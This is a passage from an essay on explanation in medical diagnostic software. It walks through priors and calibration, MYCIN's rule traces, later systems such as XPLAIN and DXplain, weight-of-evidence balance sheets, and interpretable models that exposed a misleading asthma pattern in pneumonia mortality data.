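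*Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (Darlington, 2008) describes early diagnostic programs that could list the rules they had applied but not the medical grounds for them. Their builders had included experts' rules of thumb, which were enough to reach a diagnosis, but not the theory behind them. In *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026), İlgen, Tolias and colleagues want explanations that let clinicians trace a recommendation to the literature, databases and clinical observations behind it. They add that an explanation can't make up for unreliable evidence or poor calibration.

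The doctor also needs to know whether the test patients were like hers. Take the program from the accuracy example, which detects 90% of the people with pneumonia (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 90% of those without it (its *specificity*). What a positive result means depends on how many patients have the disease to begin with:

| Patients with pneumonia | Correct positives per 1,000 patients | False positives per 1,000 patients | Share of positives that are right |
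|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 43% | 387 | 57 | 87% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 2.6% | 23 | 97 | 19% |

The software is the same in every row, so a positive result always multiplies the odds of disease by its likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. A maker who tested the program on equal numbers of sick and healthy people can truthfully advertise that a positive result is right 90% of the time. A general practitioner who believes this, and whose patients have odds of 1 to 19, will be wrong on roughly two of every three positive results.

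The program also loses its calibration when it is moved to general practice. Of 100 patients there to whom it gives a 35% probability of pneumonia, only about four would have it. If the screen displays the 43% prior, the doctor can correct the figure by dividing out the old prior odds and multiplying by her own: 0.53 / 0.75 × 0.053 = 0.037, which are odds equivalent to a probability of 3.6%. The correction and the table both assume that the findings are equally informative in every setting. They may not be, since people who go to an emergency department tend to be sicker, and severe pneumonia is easier to detect.

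*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes interviews in which clinicians and AI experts saw three templates for reporting this kind of information: Model Card, TRIPOD-AI and Model Facts. For the running case, the essentials would fit in two lines: where the patients came from, how many there were, what share had pneumonia and who confirmed the diagnosis.

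*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that clinicians should ideally know which kinds of cases a tool is more likely to get wrong, and that learning this requires measuring the tool's performance rather than explaining its output. This is correct, and it is a reason to display the tool's test results alongside the explanation.

### What would change the answer

Seeing which single finding would change the diagnosis helps the doctor decide what to recheck and which missing finding is worth getting. For example, if the program would no longer diagnose pneumonia at a temperature of 36.9 °C, she should take the patient's temperature again before ordering anything.

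For the patient at 3.6%, the figure for general practice, a fever would raise the probability to about 10%, using Baghdadi and colleagues' likelihood ratio of 3. Among van Vugt and colleagues' patients, the probability rose from 5% to 35% with a C-reactive protein level above 100 mg/L, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10. A level that high would therefore raise this patient's probability from 3.6% to roughly 27%, if the blood test and the stuffy nose are independent evidence. Few doctors would skip the X-ray at 27%. If the patient seems well, the doctor may reasonably decide that a level over 100 is too unlikely to justify a blood test, but she will know how much that result would have changed the probability.

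### When the software declines to answer

The simplest way for a program to withhold a diagnosis is to use a threshold. For example, it could show a diagnosis only if the probability is above 80% and otherwise leave the case to the doctor. Some of the clinicians in Toronto suggested such a rule, and many worried about having to dismiss even more alerts.

Other methods check for unfamiliar patients. The program can compare the new patient with those in its training data and flag the case if none are similar, as when someone enters a three-year-old's details into software trained only on adults. Developers can also train several models on different samples of the data and have the program flag any case for which the models give different results.

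*Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (2026) describes a system that passes uncertain cases to clinicians. The system recommends treatments for gynaecological cancer rather than diagnosing it, but the same principle applies. Specialists who reviewed its reports thought it had flagged the ambiguous cases appropriately. This is encouraging, but a count of the errors the flags caught would be better evidence.

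Suppose a program would be wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases if it answered them all, but it declines to answer 210. If 105 of the 200 errors fall among the cases it declines, it is right in 88% of the other 790. If it picked the 210 at random, it would be right in only about 80% of the rest, so declining would add to the doctor's work without making the program's answers more accurate.

Many of the errors that could lead a program to diagnose pneumonia would not trigger a flag. A program would catch a temperature mistyped as 396 °C, but not one mistyped as 39.6 °C, which is ordinary in a sick person. If the prior is wrong because the mix of patients has changed, each patient still resembles earlier ones. A false pattern is worse, because it is what leads the program to assign a high probability. Thresholds work only if the probabilities are well calibrated, and complex models sometimes assign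 high probabilities in cases unlike any in their training data. A doctor who assumes that an unflagged diagnosis is safe will therefore trust some diagnoses too much.

A program that correctly flags every hard case and declines to diagnose it makes its limits clear, but it gives the doctor no help with those patients. Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that conventional AI tools may be less useful in straightforward cases, where they are most accurate, and leave clinicians without help on the complex decisions where they want it.

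### What clinicians ask for

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians, of whom 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing and 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors in the surrounding community. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on diagnostic software from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated the ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions highest, at 1.42, and "should never make an incorrect diagnosis" at −0.45.

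The question was about perfection, so the answers don't show that doctors care more about explanations than about accuracy. A doctor who doesn't expect a program to be infallible may still want it to be right more often than she is. The sample is also skewed, since most of the doctors were interested enough in computers to take a course, and only 41% of those in the Stanford group who received the questionnaire returned it. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that software justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". The aim of being persuasive is worrying, because a plausible explanation need not be faithful.

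The interviews in Toronto lasted 45 to 60 minutes and used imaginary situations, such as an alarm for cardiac arrest in a patient whose doctor hadn't suspected one. The clinicians wanted to see the findings behind the prediction and how certain it was; overall accuracy wasn't enough for them. They saw explanations largely as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They liked the idea of seeing similar past cases when working out a diagnosis, but not in an emergency, when there is no time to read them. All ten already knew about machine learning tools, but the software they discussed was hypothetical, so none of them had used it.

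In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested their own system with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. The system shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which findings drove it, and gives a written recommendation. During development, clinicians had rejected bare risk scores because these did not show how the disease had progressed. The 16 who tried the finished system also wanted it to suggest follow-up tests and link surprising results to clinical guidelines. Senior doctors examined the data to challenge the system, while junior doctors used the system to organise their own analysis. Darlington reports a similar divide in older research, in which experts used explanations to settle disagreements and explore other diagnoses, and trainees used them to learn.

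Language models do not yet meet these wishes. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians perceive such models, evaluators found that the models' diagnostic reasoning often lacked sufficient evidence.

The kind of explanation users prefer also depends on their work. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, the specialists who run the heart-lung machine during operations preferred a decision tree to a chart of probabilities or an example of what would have changed the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues had 25 physicians think aloud over difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while using eight kinds of AI information. Each kind affected their reasoning differently, for instance by helping them resolve a contradiction or consider an alternative. The physicians valued information that added to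 what they knew and suited the decision they were making. Their decisions were about treatment, but in diagnosis too, a doctor who has already thought of pneumonia presumably gains little from a program that only names it.

Doctors may not decide better when they get what they ask for. Clinicians using Zhu and colleagues' system felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but were about as accurate as before. In Bussone and colleagues' study, participants accepted more wrong diagnoses when they were given fuller explanations, a problem that later trials examined more closely. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), which covers 82 user studies, states at the start that the value of such explanations in practice still needs proof.

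### Whether the user can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check whether the answer is correct. This criterion doesn't depend on what users like.

Fok and Weld use the example of a maze. If a program reports only that there is a way out, the user has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it draws the path, she can trace it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. If the maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest, one path is not enough, because a shorter one may lead to another exit. Fok and Weld expect that the program would have to draw the best path to each exit. A diagnosis resembles the maze with three exits. The reasons for pneumonia can all be sound while a cold explains the same findings better, so the doctor needs to see the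 case for both.

Fok and Weld support the criterion with 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation didn't let people check the answer, and the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In five, the explanation did let people check the answer, and the pair did better than either alone. In the remaining three, the pair also did better, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. These results fit the criterion well, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and the five successes came from mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks. The only medical result, on the treatment of sepsis, was a failure.

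They think explanations in medicine usually fail the test, because a list of weights shows how the program reached its answer, not whether the answer is right. A patient with a fever and crackles, which are good reasons to suspect pneumonia, can turn out to have bronchitis. A program can also reach a correct diagnosis for a bad reason, and a doctor who spots that reason may reject the diagnosis.

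A general practitioner can't verify pneumonia from a screen, and even hospitals often can't be sure of it. But she can check much of what led the software to that diagnosis. She can retake the temperature, compare the prior with the rate in her own practice, look up the study behind a weight and order the blood test. Fok and Weld allow for such partial checks, since they regard verification as a matter of degree and think that an explanation can help by making it easier. A check may expose an error, such as a mistyped temperature, without showing that the patient's lungs are healthy.

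Fok and Weld also hold that, for a single decision, it matters more that an explanation lets the user check the verdict than that it is faithful to how the program reached it. That makes sense when the explanation points to something outside the program, but less sense when it lists the program's inputs. If the software marks a shadow on an X-ray and the radiologist can see that it is pneumonia, it hardly matters whether the shadow produced the verdict. But if the screen lists a temperature of 36.9 °C and the program used 39.6 °C, the doctor will check the listed number, find it correct and trust a verdict based on a different number. So an explanation has to give the doctor something she can compare with the patient, the record or a published study, and any part that describes what the program did has to be faithful.

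## Tracing the rules that a program applied

One way to get a faithful explanation is to build the program from rules that a person can read and record which ones it applies. Researchers at Stanford University did this in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and later on meningitis, inflammation of the membranes around the brain.

### If-then rules and certainty factors

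MYCIN had about 500 rules, each made up of conditions and a conclusion. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, Van Melle gives a typical rule: if a bacterium is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) that measures how strongly to believe a statement. When the program is not certain that a rule's conditions hold, it lowers the certainty of the conclusion. If the rule has several conditions, the program bases this reduction on the least certain one.

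A doctor would be mistaken to read a certainty factor of 0.74 as a 74% chance, because certainty factors aren't probabilities. In one consultation, MYCIN listed eight candidates for the identity of a single bacterium, with *E. coli* at 0.74, *Bacteroides* at 0.7 and the other six lower. The eight values add up to about 2.5, but the probabilities of competing answers can't add up to more than 1.

The program used *backward chaining*, starting from what it had to find out and working back to the facts it needed. To identify a bacterium, it looked up every rule whose conclusion concerned the bacterium's identity. If a condition in one of those rules was still unknown, the program made finding it out a new goal and looked up the rules for that goal. When no rule could supply the fact, the program asked the doctor, and if the doctor didn't know, it ignored the rule that needed the fact.

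### The WHY and HOW commands

A doctor could respond to a question from MYCIN by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital.

When the doctor typed WHY, the program displayed its goal, which was to identify the bacterium's family, and the rule it was trying to apply, rule 37. Three of the rule's conditions already held: the bacterium was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught it outside hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8) that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

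The doctor typed WHY again, which now meant "why does the family matter?" The program displayed rule 3, which uses the family to identify the exact bacterium.

Each line of these answers had a number, so the doctor could refer to a line and type HOW to ask how the program had established it. For example, the program had established that the bacterium could grow with or without oxygen by applying rule 27, which gave 0.8 for that and 0.2 for a bacterium that grows only without oxygen. When the doctor asked how it had established that the bacterium was gram-negative, the reply was "You said so", followed by the number of the question the doctor had answered.

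MYCIN produced these answers from a record of every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried for each goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. WHY moves up this record, from a question to the rule that needs the answer and the goal that the rule serves. Users can move down the record with HOW, from a conclusion to the rules and answers behind it. Someone who has entered a temperature of 39.6 °C instead of 36.9 °C can follow HOW down to "You said so" and find the mistake.

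The record also let doctors ask why the program had rejected a diagnosis. When a doctor asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus*, the program showed a rule that requires the bacterium to be round, but the bacterium in this case was rod-shaped.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful because it translated into English the same rules that it ran. At the time, programmers could instead write explanations in advance and attach them to parts of the program. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, points out that someone can then change the program without changing the text, so that the explanation describes something the program no longer does.

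### Gorry's demand

The WHY command began as a programmer's tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the MYCIN team, Edward Shortliffe had added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in programming code, to help him find errors. The team then realised that an English version would tell a doctor, at least in part, why the program was asking a question.

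In 1973 Anthony Gorry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published an essay that made explanation itself a research goal. His group had built a program that advised on acute kidney failure by weighing the probabilities and values of different outcomes. It made good decisions, but Gorry thought a program for helping clinicians couldn't rely on this method alone. He argued that if experts were to use and improve a program themselves, it had to show them the steps and facts behind each conclusion in terms they understood, so that they could correct any errors.

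MYCIN's builders thought this applied to ordinary users as well as experts. Randall Davis replaced the RULE command with WHY and added HOW, and over the next two years explanation became a major part of the project. The builders were relying on intuition, since Teach and Shortliffe didn't survey physicians about what they wanted until years later.

Gorry's move also took the field away from probability. In *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, Szolovits and Pauker describe him as rejecting both the earlier flowcharts and the earlier probabilistic methods. The new programs were easier to question, but they no longer had a separate number for the prior probability.

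### Finding the bad rule

Suppose a program for coughs and colds works like MYCIN and has four rules, invented here for illustration:

- Rule 1: If the patient has a cough, there is evidence (0.6) of a respiratory infection.
- Rule 2: If the patient has a stuffy head, there is strong evidence (0.9) of congestion.
- Rule 3: If the patient has a respiratory infection and congestion, there is strong evidence (0.8) of pneumonia.
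- Rule 4: If the patient has a respiratory infection and a runny nose, there is strong evidence (0.8) of a cold.

To test for pneumonia, the program uses Rule 3, which requires a respiratory infection and congestion. It asks about a cough, which can establish the infection under Rule 1, and a stuffy head, which can establish congestion under Rule 2. The user answers yes to both. The program multiplies the certainty of Rule 3's less certain condition, 0.6, by the rule's own certainty, 0.8, which gives pneumonia a certainty of 0.48. To test for a cold, the program asks about a runny nose. The user says no because his nose is blocked, so Rule 4 fails. Only pneumonia has any support, so the program displays "pneumonia".

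Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but "congestion" was meant to refer to the lungs in Rule 3 and the nose in Rule 2. If the user asks HOW the program arrived at pneumonia, it displays Rule 3. If he then asks HOW it established congestion, it displays Rule 2 and his own answer about the stuffy head. A doctor would see the mistake at once, and many patients would too. Asking why the program rejected a cold exposes another fault, because a rule for colds ought to accept a blocked nose.

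William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, noticed there that the meaning of a term tends to widen as people add rules that use it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) calls this "concept broadening" and says he no longer believes that careful design can prevent it.

The maker can repair Rule 3 by rewriting it to require congested lungs and adding a rule that infers congested lungs from a chest examination. If twenty other rules mention congestion, somebody also has to check which kind each one refers to. Van Melle says that people could add, delete or change single rules in MYCIN without drastically affecting the rest. Clancey, however, remembers the team moving away from the idea that rules were independent and towards designing and maintaining them as a whole.

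The trace wouldn't help much if the problem were the prior, meaning how common the rule's author assumed the disease to be. An author in an emergency department, where pneumonia may be common, might give Rule 3 a factor of 0.8, while one in general practice might choose 0.3. The trace shows the factor but not which patients its author had in mind. The factor may also not measure likelihood alone. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found that many of MYCIN's factors combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. So 0.8 could mean that such patients usually have pneumonia, or that missing it would be dangerous.

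### What the rules leave out

One of MYCIN's rules said not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under 8. Clancey recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. It is correct because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN applied the rule correctly without that information, so nobody had put it in, and users couldn't get it by repeatedly asking WHY.

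A doctor who knows the reason for a rule can judge when to break it, while one who knows only the rule has no basis for deciding. For example, if a child might die of an infection that only tetracycline would cure, a doctor who knows that the rule against prescribing it exists to prevent stained teeth can see that treating the infection matters more.

The experts who supplied such rules often couldn't justify them either, or did so slowly and tentatively. Some of the reasons doctors pass on are wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey writes that research has discredited this explanation, though it still helps students remember the sign. A program that printed it would give a plausible but false reason for a sound rule.

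A trace also can't justify the order of the questions. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. If the rule about alcoholism had a lower number than the one about steroids, the program asked about drinking first, for no medical reason. A doctor, by contrast, might ask a coughing patient about breathlessness before a stuffy nose because the answer tells her how urgent the case is.

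Sometimes a rule's author had a reason but left it implicit. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before checking whether he is an alcoholic, on the assumption that children aren't alcoholics. MYCIN displayed the two conditions in the same way, as if age were evidence for the diagnosis.

In 1979 Swartout asked medical students and doctors in specialist training to try the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that calculated doses of the heart drug digitalis. He sat with them and answered their questions himself. One user, asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, wondered whether "stable" included kidneys that worked badly but weren't getting worse. Others wanted reasons, such as why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could explain its methods, but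 it couldn't answer either kind of question.

The program's traces could also be hard to follow. To explain how it had dealt with an underactive thyroid, the program listed steps such as adding the condition to the "reasons of reduction" and setting a factor to 0.67. The list accurately recorded what the program did, but much of it was bookkeeping, and users had to work out for themselves that the patient would get a smaller dose.

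### Supplying the missing reasons

Clancey wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to the site, multiply and cause symptoms. The program explained a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis by stating that alcoholism lets bacteria from the mouth and throat enter the lungs and lowers the patient's resistance to infection.

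Clancey argues against writing these reasons into the rules and diagnosing from them directly, because doctors usually can't observe the intermediate steps. They often use the diagnosis to infer how the bacteria got in. Experts mostly associate findings directly with diseases, and turn to causes when something is odd or they want to check that the diagnosis fits all the findings.

To explain the order in which the program asked questions, William Clancey designed NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN that kept its plan for making a diagnosis separate from its medical facts. The plan consisted of general rules for handling possible diseases, so NEOMYCIN could explain its overall approach as well as the individual steps.

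Swartout solved this by having a computer write the program. His system, XPLAIN, started from general principles for applying treatments and from medical facts, such as the fact that high calcium makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely when a patient is on digitalis. An automatic programmer used both to break the goal of giving the drug into smaller and smaller steps, and it recorded how it arrived at each one. When a doctor asked why the program reduced the dose, XPLAIN found the relevant part of that record and translated it into English. The old program also reduced the dose for high calcium, but only its programmer had known the reason.

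Swartout (1983) reports that XPLAIN reproduced major portions of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor and gave better explanations, though this is his own assessment. The reasons XPLAIN gives are faithful in a stronger sense than MYCIN's, because XPLAIN used them to generate its rules. They can still be medically wrong. If someone had entered a false fact about calcium, XPLAIN would have written a bad step and then justified it fluently.

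In the example of the four rules for coughs and colds, a reason would make the error even easier to see. If Rule 3 came with the note "infected lung tissue fills with fluid", a user who hadn't noticed the two meanings of "congestion" could still see that the rule wasn't about a blocked nose.

How much of the reasoning to show depends on the reader. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe a prototype in which users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. In their example, overactive parathyroid glands lead to kidney stones through a chain of seven steps. A user at level 3 learns only that the glands raise blood calcium, which causes the stones. A user at level 7 who asks how the glands break down bone gets an answer about cell activity and a signalling molecule.

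Each concept in the chain has a complexity score. The program displays concepts from the user's level up to two points above it, and extends the range by two when the user asks for more detail. It also includes very important concepts, whatever their complexity. The builders had to assign all these scores by hand.

By 1993 Clancey had come to think the approach treated users too much as people who lacked knowledge. He now expected the user and the program to work out explanations together. He also wished he had given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find patients it got wrong and explain why it failed.

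### The program as an oracle

At the University of Pittsburgh, the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers tried to cover far more of medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers describe the resulting program in *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. It compared the patient's findings with stored profiles of diseases, ranked the candidates, and asked for more findings when it couldn't distinguish between them. By some accounts it covered 70–80% of the diagnoses in internal medicine.

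The first version, completed in 1974, was designed as if the doctor couldn't solve the problem and was there to enter data. Randolph Miller, who had helped to build it, came to reject this idea. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argue that the early developers' ambitious model of how software should support diagnosis helped to keep such systems out of widespread use. In the "Greek oracle" model, the doctor supplies the facts and waits for a pronouncement, much as the user with the cough gets only the word "pneumonia".

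The criticism is credible because it comes from inside the project, but the model can't have been the only problem. A consultation with INTERNIST-I took 30 to 90 minutes, too long for most clinics even if the doctor is happy to be told the answer.

WHY and HOW don't fully meet the objection either. A doctor using MYCIN could question every step, but the program still determined which questions it asked and when. The Pittsburgh team went further when it replaced INTERNIST-I with a program called Quick Medical Reference. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, the redesign reflected the team's view that users should control the interaction.

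DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital first released in 1986, leaves the conclusion more open. The doctor enters findings and gets a ranked list of diseases, with the evidence for each and suggestions for what to check next. The ranking depends on how strongly each finding supports a disease, how important the finding is, and how common the disease is. For a patient with a cough and a stuffy head, the doctor could compare the evidence for pneumonia with the evidence for a cold.

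The evidence beside each disease matters because the correct diagnosis is often well down the list. A 2004 review by Bravata and colleagues covered an evaluation of DXplain on 103 internal medicine cases. The program listed the correct diagnosis in 73% of them, but at an average rank of 10.7.

Hospitals have used DXplain mainly for teaching, and it hasn't been widely used in everyday practice. It is still useful for suggesting diagnoses, though. In a small 2025 comparison by Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, it tended to do better than language models, but Hoffer is one of DXplain's developers, and language models have improved since.

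### What became of rule traces

*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) found that most expert systems, which are programs built on experts' knowledge, had poorer explanation features than MYCIN had three decades earlier, and that developers had seldom used the more advanced methods in real applications. Lacave and Diez also criticize MYCIN's own approach because it is very hard to turn the trace into a coherent argument when a conclusion depends on a long chain of rules. A doctor who can quickly check two rules about congestion may not have time to check thirty.

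Simple diagnostic programs were more widely adopted than ambitious ones. *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Miller, 1994) reports that no single system was in widespread use, but that diagnostic software, most of it simple, had become ubiquitous.

Rule traces work best in software of that kind, where the chain may be only one rule long. If a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, the patient record can display an alert that names the drug and the allergy. The alert is in effect MYCIN's answer to a HOW question, and the doctor can check it by asking what happened when the patient last took penicillin.

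## Adding up the evidence in view of the user

Almost no single finding settles whether a patient has pneumonia, and a long chain of rules is a clumsy way to record many small shifts in the odds. A program can instead give each finding a number, add up the numbers and display the whole calculation. Some developers returned to probability after trying other methods, and *Toward Normative Systems* describes how this happened with Pathfinder, a diagnostic program for pathologists.

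### Weights of evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each finding. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

The *weight of evidence* of a finding is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. It is positive if the finding favours the disease, negative if the finding counts against it, and zero if the finding makes no difference. Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones (1984) applied weights of evidence to dyspepsia (indigestion) in *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems*. In *Taking a calculated risk*, Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues derive an index that uses the answers to 14 simple questions to estimate a patient's chance of having an ulcer.

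Suppose a doctor has examined the person with the cough and the stuffy head, and the program displays the following balance sheet for pneumonia. The likelihood ratios are illustrative, and the one for crackles is on the high side. The points are natural logarithms, multiplied by 100 and rounded to avoid decimals.

| Entry | Likelihood ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 5% of coughing patients | | −294 |
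| Stuffy nose | 0.7 | −36 |
| Fever | 3 | +110 |
| Low oxygen | 4 | +139 |
| Crackles | 3 | +110 |
| **Total** | | **+29** |

A total of 0 would mean a probability of 50%, and +29 means about 57%. The low oxygen reading contributes more than any other finding, so the doctor looks at it first. The reading puzzles her because the patient is chatting in full sentences. She checks the record and finds that it belongs to another patient. When she removes it, the total falls to −110 and the probability to about 25%.

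As in Ebell's example, a doctor might order an X-ray first at the lower figure but prescribe antibiotics straight away at the higher one, so the stray reading could have changed the treatment.

With the emergency department's prior of 43%, the first line would be −28 and the probability 83%, even without the oxygen reading.

### When findings overlap

The sum is valid only if the findings are independent given the disease. Among people with pneumonia, those with a fever must be no more likely than the rest to have a fast pulse, and the same must hold among people without pneumonia. In reality a fever speeds up the heart whatever its cause. Suppose the counts look like this:

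| | Fever | Fast pulse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with pneumonia | 60 | 50 | 42 |
| 100 people with other coughs | 20 | 25 | 12 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

A program that assumes independence multiplies 3 by 2 and gives the pair a ratio of 6, although the true ratio is 3.5. If the doctor adds a fast pulse to the corrected balance sheet, the program raises the probability from 25% to 40%, when it should raise it only to 28%.

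The error grows with every overlapping finding. If the program also counts sweating and shivering at a ratio of 2 each, it displays 73%, though neither may add much to the temperature reading. Similarly, a patient with no fever, no sweating and a slow pulse gets a probability that is too low, because the program counts much the same reassuring evidence three times. Every line on the sheet can be correct by itself, so a doctor will notice the problem only if she knows which findings tend to occur together.

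Logistic regression, which Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones's paper also draws on, reduces this problem by estimating all the weights together:

log odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a finding, for instance 1 for fever and 0 for no fever, and each b is the weight of that finding. A computer chooses the weights that best fit the records of past patients. Since fever is already in the sum, the weight of a fast pulse reflects only what it adds to the prediction beyond fever.

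The user can still read the sum line by line, but each weight now depends on which other findings are in the model, so a doctor can't check the weight for a fast pulse against a study of fast pulses alone. Deleting a line also becomes less exact. If low oxygen and fast breathing tend to occur together, the weight for fast breathing is right only while oxygen is in the sum. When the user deletes oxygen, the program should ideally switch to a version of the model fitted without it.

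Point scores such as Diehr's, which subtracts 2 for a runny nose, simplify the weights to small whole numbers that a doctor can add in her head. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that rounding the weights from a logistic regression, the obvious way to make such a score, tends to make it inaccurate. Her group's method, RiskSLIM, searches directly for the best whole numbers between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each finding it uses. One of her collaborators had spent months trying to build such a score by hand, adding and dropping findings and rounding the results.

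### Curves in place of fixed weights

A fixed weight per degree of temperature means that every extra degree has the same effect. In pneumonia this is wrong, since a very low temperature is a bad sign as well as a very high one. A *generalised additive model* replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

log odds = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(breathing rate) + …

To see how many points a patient's temperature contributes, the doctor finds the temperature on the horizontal axis of a graph and reads the points off the curve. The program adds up the points from all the graphs.

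*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such a model, built to predict which patients with pneumonia would die of it. Its temperature curve is low from 36 °C to 40 °C, somewhat higher below 36 °C, and much higher above 40.5 °C. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1 to the log odds, multiplying the odds of death by at least 2.7. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86, so the odds of death for an 86-year-old are about 1.9 times those for a 40-year-old whose other findings are the same.

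The model can also include pairs of findings whose effects depend on each other. For example, the risk of dying rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest, possibly because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. The program displays each pair as a coloured grid, with one finding on each axis.

### The asthma finding

Caruana and colleagues had data on 14,199 patients with pneumonia, of whom 10.86% died. The data included 46 findings for each patient, from age and blood pressure to laboratory results and features of the chest X-ray. The purpose was to send high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. The researchers fitted the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

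They measured accuracy by the AUC, the measure on which van Vugt's model scored 0.79. Here it is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The readable model scored highest, though by a small margin, with 0.854 for the curves alone and 0.858 with ten pairs of findings added. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and two opaque methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849.

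One of its graphs showed asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors would find this odd, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

Researchers in the mid-1990s had already found the same pattern in these data. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret, but they had also tried a program that learned if-then rules. One rule it learned was that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A program that used the pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

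The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They could have removed it, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma finding, but they decided against this because there might be similar patterns that they didn't know about. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy was safe. They therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients, although on one set of data it scored only 0.77 against 0.86 for the neural network. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but someone could see the negative weight and change it.

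The 2015 model is just as simple to repair. An expert sets the asthma graph to zero or redraws it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing such models, acknowledges that zero is the cautious choice, since one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. The size of that increase is hard to learn from these data because so few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment.

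The graphs also showed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk too, probably for the same reason as asthma, and Caruana and colleagues recommended investigating both before changing their graphs. The heart rate graph had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. Whoever prepared the data had used 0 for "normal or not measured".

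An accuracy test on these data would not have exposed the asthma problem. The test patients had received the same care as the patients the program learned from, so the asthma pattern made its predictions for them more accurate. This is a serious problem for London's view that careful testing can replace understanding. A trial in which the program actually decided whom to admit could have revealed the problem, but it would have endangered patients with asthma.

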